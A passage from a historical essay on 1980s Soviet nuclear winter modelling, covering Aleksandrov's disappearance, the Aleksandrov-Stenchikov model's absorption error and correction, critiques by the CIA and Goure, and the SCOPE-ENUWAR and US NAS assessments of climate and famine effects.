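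Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid in 1985 and took no part in the later work. At the end of March he had gone to Córdoba in Spain for a conference of local authorities that had declared themselves nuclear-free. Tarko writes that Aleksandrov felt unwell when he reached Madrid on the way home, that Soviet embassy staff put him in a hotel, and that he went out for a walk and did not come back. Goure dates this to 31 March, and the magazine Environment to 1 April. He was due to defend his doctoral dissertation twenty days later. Searches found nothing, and nobody has established what happened to him. A book on nuclear winter that Velikhov edited later that year has a long chapter describing Aleksandrov's model but omits his name from every reference. In March 1988, when an international group of scientists met in Moscow to complete its work on nuclear war, MacCracken and the American climatologist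 Alan Robock went with Stenchikov to visit Aleksandrov's wife and daughter.

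## The Soviet climate model and whether it confirmed the American results

By the time Aleksandrov disappeared, his climate model had become the main support for the claim, repeated by scientists in both countries, that Soviet and American researchers had predicted nuclear winter independently. This was untrue for the amount of smoke, the most doubtful part of the argument, because the Soviet modelers took their figures from Western studies. They could still test whether that much smoke would cool the continents in a model with winds and an ocean, which the TTAPS model lacked. But they misread one of the borrowed figures, which made their simulated smoke about three times too dark, and they did not publish a correction until 1985.

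### Two layers of air and an ocean

Aleksandrov and Stenchikov joined the 1971 RAND model of the atmosphere to a model of the upper ocean. According to Goure, the Computing Center code-named the program GEA. The program treated the air up to about 12 kilometres as two layers and divided each layer into cells of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 degrees of longitude. At 45 degrees north, each cell measured about 1,300 by 1,200 kilometres, nearly three times the area of France. Only about 360 cells covered the globe, but simulating a year took 40 hours on the BESM-6. That computer was ten times as fast as an IBM personal computer but had less memory.

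For the 1983 experiment, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov started from a climate close to equilibrium, instantly darkened the air everywhere north of 12 degrees north, and tracked the temperature for a year with the smoke fixed in place. This was crude, but it went beyond TTAPS in two ways. The model's sea cooled and released heat as the air above it grew colder, and the team could map the cold instead of giving one figure for an average column of air. Moiseyev later boasted that the Americans, with much better computers, had simulated only three months.

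In 1984 the Soviet modelers let the winds carry the smoke. Normally warm air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics on either side, in two loops called Hadley cells. In the new run, heating by the smoke made the northern loop disappear, while the southern one grew and drew smoke across the equator. If this was right, countries far from the war could lose sunlight too, which a one-dimensional model could not show. But the run began with far too much smoke, already spread evenly over most of the Northern Hemisphere. When Stenchikov corrected the model a year later, the smoke took one to two months to spread through the Southern Hemisphere, significantly longer than before.

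Aleksandrov told readers of Moscow News that the glaciers of Tibet and the Cordilleras would melt and flood continents that were otherwise frozen. This prediction, one of the most dramatic, seems to be a product of the model's coarse layers. The upper layer of smoke reached down to the height of the tallest mountains, so when the sun heated the smoke, the mountains warmed as well. With only two layers of air, the model could not represent the difference between hot smoke touching a glacier and hot smoke several kilometres above it.

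### How the smoke became three times too dark

The error came from confusing extinction with absorption. TTAPS had published optical depths for extinction, which includes both the light that particles absorb and the light they scatter. In its figures, absorption made up about half of the extinction for smoke but only about 1% for dust. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov entered the whole extinction figure as absorption, so the dust in their model absorbed all the light it should have scattered, which heated the air at high altitude.

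An example shows how this could triple the figure. Suppose that the total extinction is 7, of which smoke accounts for 4.3 and dust for 2.7. (This split is only an illustration.) The absorption is then:

- Smoke: 0.5 × 4.3 ≈ 2.15.
- Dust: 0.01 × 2.7 ≈ 0.03.
- Total: about 2.2.

The Soviet runs of 1983 used an absorption optical depth of 7, and the corrected runs of 1985 used 2.2. With the sun overhead, a depth of 7 lets through 0.09% of the light, while a depth of 2.2 lets through about 11%, roughly 120 times as much.

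Michael MacCracken of Livermore, whom Goure cites, estimated that making the air that dark would have taken about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke, compared with 225 million in the TTAPS baseline. The CIA estimated about 700 million, roughly three times the baseline. Neither document shows how the figure was calculated. Both figures are more than double the top of Levi and Rothman's range, 318 million tonnes.

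Two other choices shifted the results in the same direction. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov modelled a 10,000 Mt war, twice the size of the TTAPS baseline. They also assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn, as Crutzen and Birks had, while TTAPS assumed half a million. Aleksandrov explained that the 10,000 Mt war had been the "first basic version" in an early TTAPS draft. That is plausible, since he had worked from the draft rather than the published paper.

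### The correction of 1985

In the second half of 1985 Stenchikov published corrected results, which he had worked out with P. Carl of the East German Academy of Sciences. They also changed where the smoke began. Instead of covering everything north of 12 degrees, it started in a belt between 24 and 72 degrees north, or over the continents alone, or only in the lower layer of the air, and in each case rain washed some of it out. Goure gives the results alongside those of the earlier runs:

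| Run | Absorption optical depth at the start | Greatest average cooling, northern land | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Mt war (1983) | 7 | 15 °C | about a year |
| 100 Mt attack on cities (1984) | 3 | 15 °C | about 90 days |
| Corrected, all smoke starting low (1985) | 2.2 | 8–9 °C | about 50 days |
| Corrected, some smoke starting high (1985) | 2.2 | 10 °C | about 70 days |

The table suggests that the corrected optical depth explains only part of the improvement. The attack on cities had less than half the optical depth of the 10,000 Mt war, but the greatest cooling was the same. At an optical depth of 3, the ground is already so dark that thicker smoke hardly makes it colder, though the cold lasts longer because the smoke takes longer to thin out. The correction therefore probably explains much of the quicker recovery. The smaller drop in temperature seems to come more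 from smoke that started lower and washed out sooner, which Goure also considers the most important changes.

The same table makes one of the CIA's comparisons look unfair. To show how extreme the Soviet results were, the CIA compared a fall of about 40 °C over the United States in the Soviet model with a fall of about 10 °C in Western models that included the ocean. The Western figure appears to be a broad average, while the Soviet one is for a single region. The average fall over northern land in the Soviet model was 15 °C, so the real gap was probably much smaller.

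Even the corrected cooling would have been disastrous. Temperatures over central North America, Eastern Europe, Scandinavia and Siberia still fell by 20 to 40 °C at some point in the first 40 days, though the model's grid cells were too large for the regional details to be reliable. Stenchikov concluded that the cooling would have dire ecological consequences even with less smoke and heavy washout. Sagan's estimates for wheat imply that a fall of 8 to 10 °C during the growing season would be many times the cooling needed to ruin the Canadian crop.

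Stenchikov and Carl also tried amounts of high-altitude smoke and rates of washout similar to those in American models, and got results reasonably close to the American ones. Goure cites this as a sign that the Soviet work contained nothing new. Yet it comes close to the comparison on shared inputs that American scientists had been requesting without success. It is better evidence about the climate models than the 1983 agreement, in which absorption had been tripled by mistake.

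### Golitsyn, Ginzburg and the dust of Mars

At the Institute of Atmospheric Physics in Moscow, Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg took a different approach, using dust storms on Mars as a natural example of the effect. The bibliography to Ginzburg's *The “nuclear winter” theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn* lists papers that each of them published on Martian dust in 1973, ten years before TTAPS. During the great Martian storms, dust high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight, so the dusty air grows much warmer than usual while the shaded ground grows colder. Golitsyn and Ginzburg reasoned that smoke should do the same on Earth.

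Their model was simple enough not to need a supercomputer. It had one layer for the atmosphere and one for the surface, each with a single temperature, and they could calculate how the two temperatures changed as the air became more opaque. Graphs in Ginzburg's article plot these temperatures against the air's opacity to infrared radiation, first for Mars and then for the Earth's land and ocean. Varying infrared opacity makes sense because smoke that trapped more of the ground's heat would cool the ground less.

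The work also suggested why rain might remove less smoke than the critics hoped. Warm air above cold air is stable, because the cold air is too heavy to rise through it. With less rising air, there would be fewer storms and less rain to wash out the smoke. Golitsyn and Obukhov therefore predicted long droughts on the continents. The CIA complained that Soviet scientists tended to argue against anything that would soften a nuclear winter, and cited this argument as an example, but the physics is reasonable. The size of the effect would depend on how high the smoke is and how much of it survives the first few days, while ordinary weather continues.

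Mars is still an imperfect guide. It has no oceans to supply heat and no rain to clean the air, and its dust absorbs light differently from soot. It also provides no evidence about how much smoke a burning city makes. Golitsyn and Ginzburg used Crutzen and Birks's figure of a million square kilometres of burning forest. The comparison with Mars was not theirs alone, since Sagan, Pollack and Toon had started from the same dust storms. The journal Tellus published the comparison in 1985 and Golitsyn and Ginzburg's reply to a critic a year later, so Goure was premature when he wrote in his first report that the West had disregarded their model, apart from some kind words from Sagan.

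A third Soviet group, Kondratyev, Moskalenko and Gusev, submitted *Climatic implications of nuclear war according to an one-dimensional model* (1985) in February 1984. The paper treated the atmosphere as a single column, as TTAPS had. According to the CIA, Kondratyev suggested that Aleksandrov of the Computing Center and "like-minded" colleagues had drawn conclusions far beyond what their limited work could justify.

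### What the agreement could show

The claim that the Soviet results were independent spread quickly. Goure quotes Sagan's article in Foreign Affairs, which thanked Aleksandrov, Golitsyn, Velikhov and others for "organizing independent confirmation" of a climatic catastrophe. Kapitsa told the Senate forum in December 1983 that the agreement between different groups' results made the work credible. In April 1984 Moscow News reported that Soviet and American scientists, working independently, had "produced practically identical pictures". Tarko still writes that the two countries' scientists obtained the forecasts "simultaneously and independently".

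Agreement between two studies is good evidence only if they were unlikely to make the same mistake. The Soviet and Western studies shared most of their possible sources of error. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov calculated only the climate's response themselves, and relied on Crutzen and Birks or on TTAPS for everything before it, from the targets to the darkness of the smoke. Their 1983 report gives the sources of these figures, and five of its six references are to Western publications. If the Western studies had overestimated the smoke by a factor of ten, the Soviet study would have repeated the overestimate and agreed with them just as well.

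The Soviet calculation of the climate's response was a more independent test. The Soviet atmospheric model was American in origin, so it could share the weaknesses of other American circulation models, but it differed greatly from the single-column model that TTAPS used. If a model with winds and an ocean still produced severe cooling, the result could partly resolve the doubts about TTAPS by showing that smoke as thick as TTAPS assumed would cause severe cold.

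The Soviet model's agreement with the American study, TTAPS, was weak confirmation in 1983. The two results matched best over the first 20 days, when thick smoke blocked the sun in both models and left little room for them to differ. The match may also have been partly luck. TTAPS exaggerated the cold by leaving out the ocean. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov included the ocean but exaggerated the cold by counting scattered light as absorbed. If they had read the optical depths correctly, their forecast would have been milder than the American one, which would have been more informative than a match.

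The CIA judged that the Soviet work "represents more replication than verification". That is fair for the smoke, but too harsh for the climate, because a three-dimensional model is more than a rerun of TTAPS. Calling the climate work a replication is also too generous, since a careful replication would have used the right number.

Western scientists disagreed about the work's value. Turco told Science in 1984 that it was "a very weak piece of work, crude and seriously flawed". Sagan called the simulation "still very crude" in a footnote to the same article in which he gave thanks for the confirmation. In a footnote, the CIA acknowledged that a few Western scientists, whom it did not name, considered the Soviet research original and independent and thought it added to knowledge of the subject. Goure lists Starley Thompson of NCAR among the severe critics, but in 1984 Thompson, Aleksandrov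 and Stenchikov were co-authors of an article in Ambio on three-dimensional calculations of nuclear winter.

The Moscow team did its own computing, and nobody in America dictated the answer, so Tarko's word "independently" is partly right. But the smoke figures were not independent, since by his own account the climate scientists had agreed on them together beforehand.

### Who the critics were

The harshest verdicts come from intelligence analysts whose job was to study an adversary. The National Intelligence Officer for Strategic Programs oversaw their secret assessment of December 1984, and the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy's intelligence branch coordinated it. The analysts expressly declined to judge whether the nuclear winter hypothesis was correct. Their evidence came from scientists and diplomats who had dealt with the Soviet side, foreign news reports,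 and a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. The CIA did not release the text until 2010, with deletions. The analysts may have been biased, but they weren't writing to persuade the public.

Goure worked for Science Applications International Corporation, in Virginia. The Defense Nuclear Agency paid for both of his reports and approved them for public release. The agency had a stake in the subject, since a finding that nuclear war would be suicidal would have called much of American nuclear planning into question. Goure wanted to learn whether Soviet scientists had contributed independent work, and he relied on their publications and on conversations at Erice. He too did not address whether the nuclear winter theory was valid.

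Goure's technical criticisms are more credible than his judgments about motive, because he had expert help. In the preface to his second report, he thanks MacCracken and Joseph Knox of Livermore, Alan Robock of the University of Maryland, and Alan Hecht of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The corrected Soviet runs of 1985 also support his main criticism, that the model absorbed about three times too much light. No comparable check exists for his inferences about the intentions of the people who ran it.

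The critics also confirm each other less than it may appear. The CIA reports that "internationally prominent scientists" had called the Soviet work weak, crude and seriously flawed. These are almost exactly Turco's words in Science five months earlier, and Goure quotes Turco as well. Counting the CIA, Goure and Turco as three separate verdicts on the model would repeat the mistake that the critics found in the Soviet claims.

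### Did Soviet science serve propaganda?

Goure concludes that propaganda had "clearly superseded objective scientific inquiries when this was expedient". His evidence is weakest for the original error, stronger for the delay in correcting it, and strongest for what Soviet spokesmen did after the correction.

Aleksandrov's group could have made the error innocently, since it was in a hurry and had no meteorologist. The CIA found such basic errors surprising in scientists of Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's caliber, but the same CIA assessment contains a basic error of its own. It puts the smoke from the TTAPS attack on cities at 130 trillion tons, about a million times too much, apparently because somebody mistook grams for tons. The CIA is unlikely to have exaggerated nuclear winter on purpose. Izrael's weather service did have meteorologists, but he too counted dust as an absorber in a 1985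 paper.

The delay is harder to excuse, since Western scientists pointed out the problem repeatedly. According to the CIA, by December 1984 Soviet scientists were admitting errors in private but had not changed their public forecasts. Aleksandrov was then warning that a nuclear war of any size would end the human race or reduce it to a level "lower than prehistoric". His model could not support this claim, because it calculated temperatures but not whether people would survive them.

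Slow publishing explains a little of the delay. Stenchikov's *Numerical modeling of the nuclear winter taking into account of aerosol spreading* (1986) reached its journal in September 1984 but did not appear until 1986, after he had published the corrected results elsewhere. The language of the first Soviet study is a weaker ground for suspicion than Goure suggests when he stresses that it came out only in English, for foreign readers. The short Russian version, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's *Об одном вычислительном эксперименте, моделирующем климатические последствия ядерной войны* (1984), reached a Moscow mathematics journal on 21 September 1983, the same month the English report appeared.

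Neither explanation accounts for what happened after the correction. Stenchikov described his new results in *The Night After*, the 1985 book that Velikhov edited. Velikhov left those results out of his introduction to the book and wrote that virtually any nuclear war would cause cooling of 20 to 50 °C. In January 1986 he told readers of the Soviet Literary Gazette to expect 30 to 50 °C. Moiseyev, Stenchikov's superior, predicted in November 1985 that the darkness would last about a year. Velikhov and Moiseyev almost certainly knew about the revision.

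A team at the Computing Center under Yuri Svirezhev was even more selective. For a 267-page study of nuclear war's effects on nature and population, it took the movement of the smoke from the corrected model. Although the team plainly knew of the 1985 work, it used the older, colder temperatures from the uncorrected model. From this combination, it forecast that a war in July would kill all vegetation in the Northern Hemisphere.

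Kapitsa openly defended the practice in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 1985, arguing that people should judge the risk of nuclear winter by its worst case. His argument has some merit, because nobody can run the experiment and underestimating the risk could be fatal. But a worst case is useful only if readers know that it is one, and Moiseyev and Velikhov presented theirs as a joint finding of Soviet and American scientists.

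Goure's argument also has a weakness. He takes the Center's failure to correct the model as a sign of propaganda, but then suggests that Stenchikov and Carl may have corrected it mainly to protect the Center's standing abroad. By that reasoning, nothing the Center published could have counted in its favor. The correction appeared in English in two places, where any Western specialist could read it. Goure himself reports that Soviet scientists in closed meetings generally did not dispute the milder American forecasts.

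The research also continued after political attention had shifted. In May 1986 Golitsyn and Ginzburg reexamined the Siberian fires of 1915 and concluded that the fires had burned only a tenth of the area usually reported. They also acknowledged that forest smoke differs from the smoke of burning cities, which weakened the case for the huge forest fires in earlier Soviet forecasts. That September Goure suggested that Soviet modeling might be finished. Two months later a journal received Ganopol'skii and Stenchikov's *Numerical modeling of nuclear winter* (1987), a study of how the upper ocean would cool and the climate recover.

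In 1988 a Soviet journal of atmospheric physics published nine papers in a single issue on how smoke particles clump together and how they scatter and absorb light. Ginzburg lists all nine, and Golitsyn was an author of the first. These papers were the closest Soviet scientists had come to the measurements Sagan asked for over the satellite link in 1983.

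## How the SCOPE-ENUWAR assessment was made and what it found

In June 1982, two months after Ambio published Crutzen and Birks's article, the environmental committee SCOPE took up the effects of nuclear war. Its members included the science academies of both superpowers, so it could publish a single text that both sides had approved, which neither Sagan's group nor the Computing Center in Moscow could do alone. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries worked on the project, called SCOPE-ENUWAR (Environmental Effects of Nuclear War). In 1985 they completed two volumes, one on the atmosphere and one on ecosystems, crops and people.

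### From a resolution to a report

SCOPE belonged to the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a nongovernmental federation of national academies and international scientific societies. It usually reviewed what scientists knew about subjects such as the carbon cycle or toxic chemicals. SCOPE's *Foreword* to the two volumes describes how it came to take up nuclear war. Delegates to its general assembly in Ottawa concluded that the risk of nuclear war "overshadows all other hazards to humanity and its habitat", and asked the executive committee to consider what SCOPE could do about it. In September ICSU's own assembly called for a special committee and a report that would be "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable" and would cover even a limited nuclear war.

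It then took a year to organize the study. Gilbert White, the American geographer who had led SCOPE for six years, explained in an oral history (the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Gilbert F. White*) that he and his colleagues had decided not to go ahead unless both Americans and Soviets took part, and "the Soviets finally came in on it". The disadvantage of waiting was that SCOPE would be reviewing claims that scientists in both countries were about to defend in public, since by mid-1983 the TTAPS draft was circulating and Aleksandrov was running his model.

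Sir Frederick Warner of the University of Essex chaired the nine-member steering committee. G. K. Skryabin represented the Soviet Academy of Sciences, alongside White, Crutzen, another American and members from France, Sweden, India and Japan. The committee oversaw the choice of participants and approved the report, so the Soviet Academy had a say in both. The Academy also had a say above the committee level, since SCOPE's vice-president was a Moscow microbiologist.

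ICSU and SCOPE's member academies provided the first funding. The Royal Society of London paid for an office at Essex and hosted the first and last workshops. Five American foundations, including the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, made large grants for travel and other expenses, and the scientists volunteered their time. SCOPE's list of funders includes no defense ministry, which mattered because the report had to be credible in both Washington and Moscow.

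After planning meetings in London and Stockholm, the scientists held workshops in New Delhi, Leningrad, Paris, Hiroshima and Tokyo, Delft, Toronto, Caracas and Melbourne, and then tried to reach a consensus at Essex. White explained that moving around let SCOPE reach scientists in each country and gave it a global view of the problem. The participants went to Hiroshima to learn what nuclear explosions had done to people. The Soviet Academy hosted the Leningrad workshop, which was almost certainly the May 1984 workshop that led Turco to complain of a "rehash".

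### The rules

The steering committee agreed from the start that the report would not deal explicitly with public policy. This made a joint text possible, because the scientists could agree on physical questions, such as how much sunlight a gram of soot absorbs, even though they could never have agreed on missile defense or arms cuts. The committee kept to the rule on weapons and treaties, but the report did take a position on how seriously to treat the danger. SCOPE's foreword ends by warning that playing down the effects of nuclear war would be "a fundamental disservice to the future of global civilization". In November 1984 the project also co-sponsored a meeting with scholars of ethics in Bellagio, Italy, where participants called for science and religion to work together for peace.

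SCOPE next had to choose how pessimistic to be. It considered worst-case, risk and "most probable" analyses and settled on what it called a "middle ground" between minimum and worst cases. This clearly broke with the worst-case approach that Kapitsa was defending in public. But the middle depends on where one thinks the ends are, and SCOPE attached no probabilities to its ranges. It treated 100 million tonnes of smoke as more reasonable than 500 million, but did not say how much more likely it thought the lower figure was.

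SCOPE also avoided tying its results to a single war scenario. Research could reduce the uncertainty about smoke and weather, but nobody could predict how many weapons the two sides would fire, at what targets, or in which month. Wherever possible, SCOPE therefore started from physical quantities, such as a given mass of smoke or a period of frost, and estimated their effects. If someone later produced a better estimate of the smoke, readers could look up the matching effects without redoing the analysis.

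Organizing the report around amounts of smoke also had a political advantage, whether or not the committee intended it. American scientists had been asking without success for Soviet war scenarios, which official doctrine made almost impossible to publish. Soviet scientists could contribute to this report without naming the cities that might burn.

Finally, the authors had to describe their disagreements. The steering committee claimed a "general consensus" but not unanimity on every point. One dispute concerned fires outside cities. Turco (1986) explains in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* that two researchers, Small and Bush, had found 10 to 100 times less fuel around rural targets than earlier studies assumed. Turco considered their method more thorough than earlier ones, but some of their assumptions were open to question, and SCOPE's own analysis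 raised their estimate about tenfold. The dispute did not threaten the main result, because only about 10% of the smoke from burning vegetation is black carbon, compared with half or more of the smoke from burning oil and plastics.

### Who held the pen

Six scientists wrote the volume on the atmosphere, Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues' *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1986), and none of them was Soviet. The title page lists Barrie Pittock at Australia's national research organization and Crutzen in West Germany. The other four, Ackerman, Turco, MacCracken and Charles Shapiro of San Francisco State University and Livermore, were in California. Aleksandrov and Golitsyn appear below them, among seven people listed as having worked "in collaboration with" the six. SCOPE still included Aleksandrov's name, although he had been missing for months by then.

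The second volume, *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Harwell and Hutchinson, 1985), has the same imbalance. Mark Harwell and Thomas Hutchinson led it with three others, all working in the West, and the contents page credits every chapter to some combination of the five. About 200 scientists contributed through workshops and reviews. The chapter on crops, *Potential Effects of Nuclear War on Agricultural Productivity* (Harwell and Cropper, 1985), lists 13 primary contributors, none of them Soviet, judging by their names.

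The authors' earlier work may matter more here than their nationality. Crutzen had started the subject, and Ackerman and Turco had co-written the TTAPS paper, so three of the first volume's six authors were reviewing a hypothesis they had helped to create. Crutzen also sat on the committee that approved the result. This is hard to avoid in a new field, where the people who know most are usually those who started it. Pittock, MacCracken and Shapiro had less at stake, and MacCracken had found serious faults in the Soviet model. Still, the volume is best read as a careful review from inside the field.

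### What the first volume found

NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about 24,000 strategic and theater warheads with a combined yield of about 12,000 Mt. SCOPE's scenario for a plausible large war used half of this yield, about 6,000 Mt, in more than 12,000 warheads. SCOPE cautioned that the amount of smoke would depend less on the total yield than on the number of explosions over cities and industrial centers.

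The assessment estimated smoke from the amount of fuel available to burn. The cities and suburbs of Europe, North America and the Soviet Union held more than 10,000 million tonnes of wood and paper. A few thousand million tonnes of oil, plastics, asphalt and similar materials were concentrated in cities and industrial areas. Fewer than a hundred of the largest urban areas held more than a quarter of the developed world's combustible material. If a quarter to 30% of each type of fuel burned, the wood and paper would produce from tens of millions to a little over 100 million tonnes of smoke, and the oil and plastics another 50 to 150 million. After the assumed early losses to rain, 50 to 150 million tonnes would remain in the air, including about 30 million tonnes of black carbon.

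If the war came between spring and early autumn, land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40 °C within a few days, provided the smoke was plentiful, rose several kilometers or more, and stayed overhead long enough. The patches would drift, so a region might freeze, recover somewhat and freeze again. Averaged over the northern middle latitudes, summer temperatures could fall to those of autumn or early winter for weeks, and summer storms would nearly stop. Inland areas of the subtropics could come close to freezing, and the monsoon, the main source of rain for much of Asia and Africa, could fail.

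A war in winter would affect the weather far less at first, because the sun is already weak and the land already cold, leaving less warmth for the smoke to take away. SCOPE thought the result in many places might be hard to distinguish from an occasional severe winter, though it would affect most of the northern middle latitudes at once and bring frost to regions that rarely or never have it. The Soviet forecasts of an almost certain deep freeze included no exception for a winter war.

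In the Southern Hemisphere, thin layers of smoke could arrive within one or two weeks. Cooling there would probably be no more than several degrees, because a war in the northern summer would occur during the southern cool season. The estimates for later months were less certain. Sunlight might lift part of the smoke into the stratosphere, where it could remain for a year or more and cool the whole globe by several degrees. Few simulations covered this period, and the assessment listed it among the subjects that most needed work. The project's update in 1987 and 1988 returned to it.

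Other harms were smaller or harder to judge. Nitrogen oxides from the fireballs could reduce ozone over the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30%, with recovery taking several years. That calculation assumed clean air, and smoke in the stratosphere might make the loss much larger. In the first days, fallout could kill unprotected people over about 7% of the land of the two alliances. Global fallout would give people in the north an average lifetime dose of only 10 to 20 rads, enough to raise cancer rates by a few percent at most. SCOPE-ENUWAR acknowledged that scientists had given only cursory attention to poisonous chemicals from burning cities.

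ICSU had also asked about limited war, which SCOPE covered in little detail. SCOPE noted that even attacks on military targets could start large fires, but its summary gives no separate estimate for a small war. It also gives no threshold, although the arguments over strategy were about a threshold.

### Why hunger became the main conclusion

The biologists needed to know how cold, dark and dry it would get, but the physicists could offer only ranges, which they were still revising. Harwell's group instead asked how much disturbance crops and food supplies could withstand. They found that it was so little that much of the climate dispute no longer mattered.

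*Integration of Effects on Human Populations* (Harwell and Harwell, 1985) summarizes how much cold crops can withstand. Even a brief spell near or below freezing in the growing season would destroy almost any grain crop. Rice, the staple for much of the world, is more delicate. A few nights at 10 °C, or even 15 °C at the wrong time, leave the plants alive but without grain. If the temperature over a whole growing season averages 5 to 7 °C below normal, most crops yield little or nothing, and some suffer from a drop of only 1 to 3 °C. SCOPE forecast temperature drops several times larger than these for land under dense smoke.

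Food supplies would suffer from the loss of trade as well as from the cold. Farmers in many countries depend on imported fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, and the war would probably ruin the countries that export them. It would also cut off grain from the United States and Canada. Harwell and Harwell calculated that imports made up 12% of the world's grain supply, and 23% in Africa. Even a loss of about 10% can be dangerous. In the Bengal famine of 1943, a loss of that share of the rice, together with economic disruption, accompanied the deaths of 3 million people.

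Sagan had already warned that people in Japan could starve even if the country was not attacked, and Harwell and Harwell estimated how much of its population Japan could feed without imports. They assumed that Japan was not bombed and its weather did not change, that no grain was fed to animals, and that people lived on 2,000 kilocalories a day, three-quarters of it from grain. Japan's own harvest could then support only about half of its people.

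The next step was to count the food in storage. Wendell Cropper did most of this work. Cropper and Harwell (1985), in *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, examined 15 countries with 63% of the world's population and made simpler estimates for another 120. They divided the energy in a country's grain by the number of people and by 2,000 kilocalories a day. For China, just before a harvest, the sum runs roughly as follows:

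- Grain left over from the previous harvest: 53 million tonnes, at 3,420 kilocalories per kilogram, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories.
- Needs: 1,034 million people × 2,000 kilocalories = 2.1 × 10¹² kilocalories a day.
- Duration: about 88 days.

Their published figure is 86 days. The same arithmetic gives the Soviet Union about 100 days and India about 25. Stores are much larger just after a harvest, so the month of the war would make a great difference to food as well as to the weather:

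| Country | Days of grain at the yearly low | Days at a middle level | Days with a full harvest in store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 66 | 586 | 1,105 |
| Australia | 566 | 1,211 | 1,856 |
| Brazil | 17 | 233 | 433 |
| Canada | 988 | 1,935 | 2,866 |
| China | 86 | 274 | 456 |

Canada's crops are among the most vulnerable in the study, since a cooling of a few degrees could wipe out its wheat, but its survivors would have enough food for years if someone could deliver it. Brazil was an unlikely target and lies far from the northern smoke, but it would have only two and a half weeks of grain if war came at a time of year when its stocks were low.

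Most of the assumptions behind these figures are optimistic, so in these respects the calculation gives an upper limit on survival. Food goes only to people who will survive the year, and everyone else dies immediately without eating anything. Nobody hoards food or fights over it. In countries at war, bombs destroy food and people in the same proportion, so the supply per survivor does not change.

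Cropper and Harwell's analysis makes the severe assumption that no country grows any food for a year and none sells food to another. They state that this is a test of vulnerability, not a prediction. They thought Argentina and Australia, which both export grain, might escape with little damage to their farming.

For later years, Harwell and Harwell assumed some crops would be harvested. With the climate unchanged but imports, fuel and fertilizer cut off, the 15 countries together could feed between 60% and 130% of their people. (The figure can exceed 100% because people would eat the grain that normally goes to livestock.) If temperatures also fell by 1 to 5 °C and rainfall by 10 to 50%, they could feed between 30% and 80%. In a world of 4.7 billion people, that would mean roughly 0.9 to 3.3 billion deaths, which Harwell and Harwell round to "one to a few billion". They expected the explosions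 to kill several hundred million, and warned against adding the two figures because some people would be counted twice.

SCOPE concluded that a large nuclear war would put most of the world's population at risk of starvation, including people in countries that were not at war. It added that many of the physicists' unresolved questions were now less important, because even effects at the low end of their estimates could devastate farming.

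That argument is the strongest in either volume, but it is easy to stretch too far. It makes the danger much less dependent on the amount of smoke, because a model that exaggerated the cooling threefold could still be right about the damage to rice. But even without any climate change, the estimated loss ranges from none of the population to 40%, which overlaps with the range for a damaged climate. The outcome depends heavily on whether people would eat the grain meant for animals and whether governments would share it out, and SCOPE-ENUWAR considered such questions too speculative to estimate. It had shown that the world's food system was fragile, but predicting how many people would die still meant guessing about politics as much as weather.

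### The American report of December 1984

The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, had reached similar conclusions about the atmosphere a few months earlier in *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). The Defense Department requested the study in early 1983, and the Defense Nuclear Agency, which also paid for Goure's reports, funded it. The report lists a committee of 18 Americans, including two retired vice admirals. The department asked the committee to consider only the atmosphere, not the consequences for life, so its task excluded hunger, which became SCOPE's main finding.

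SCOPE preferred ranges, while the Americans used a single fixed war scenario. In the National Academies' *The Baseline Nuclear Exchange*, the two sides explode 25,000 weapons, half of what they own, with a total yield of 6,500 Mt. About 1,500 Mt of this falls on the thousand largest urban areas of the two alliances. The committee described this scenario as neither the most likely war nor the worst.

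The committee then assumed 180 million tonnes of smoke, more than the top of SCOPE's range, but gave far wider limits, from 20 to 650 million. George Carrier of Harvard, who chaired the committee, explains why in *Nuclear Winter* (1986). He thought that the amount of fuel and the fraction burned were each uncertain by a factor of at least two, and that the fraction that becomes smoke and the fraction of smoke that stays in fine particles were each uncertain by at least three. Multiplying these factors (2 × 2 × 3 × 3) gives 36, whereas SCOPE's highest figure is only three times its lowest. SCOPE's narrower range is partly reasonable, because the extremes in Carrier's range require all four estimates to err in the same direction. But a reader who saw only SCOPE's range could easily conclude, wrongly, that scientists knew the amount of smoke to within a factor of three.

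For a summer war, Carrier reports possible intermittent temperature drops of about 20 °C in the northern temperate zone over a few weeks. He called such results suggestive and "definitely not predictions". Some reviewers of the draft wanted the committee to state that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee refused, arguing that the stakes were too high to wait for a strong scientific case and that people would mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation. It concluded that there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern land.

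Joseph Knox of Livermore, who had been at the Moscow meeting that August, thought even the NAS report was too sure in places. In his covering memo to colleagues, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (Knox, 1984), he complained that it had played down the uncertainty about smoke from forest and city fires "a bit", but he was relieved that it was as good as it was.

Turco compared these reports with a Canadian one in 1986 and found that "in each case the findings are similar". He had himself served on the American committee, co-written SCOPE's first volume and helped to produce the original TTAPS study. Toon and Birks were also on the American committee, which thanked Ackerman and MacCracken for their help. Because the American and SCOPE reports shared contributors, they cannot count as independent confirmation of each other, and the same is true of the Soviet and American forecasts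 of 1983. The American committee's refusal to dismiss the danger is more telling, because it had military members, military funding and reviewers who doubted that any calculation was possible.

### What Soviet participation added

Soviet scientists gave SCOPE little data. The first volume's list of needed research begins with measurements of smoke from large fires, especially from burning oil and plastics. The authors had to extrapolate from much smaller fires. Soviet records of forest fires might have improved estimates of how smoke spreads and washes out of the air, though they would not have answered the question about smoke from burning cities. The second volume did use Soviet work. Harwell and Harwell cite Svirezhev's team's estimates of deaths from the explosions and of farm losses without fuel and fertilizer. Neither estimate depends on the temperatures in the team's climate forecasts,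 which were too low.

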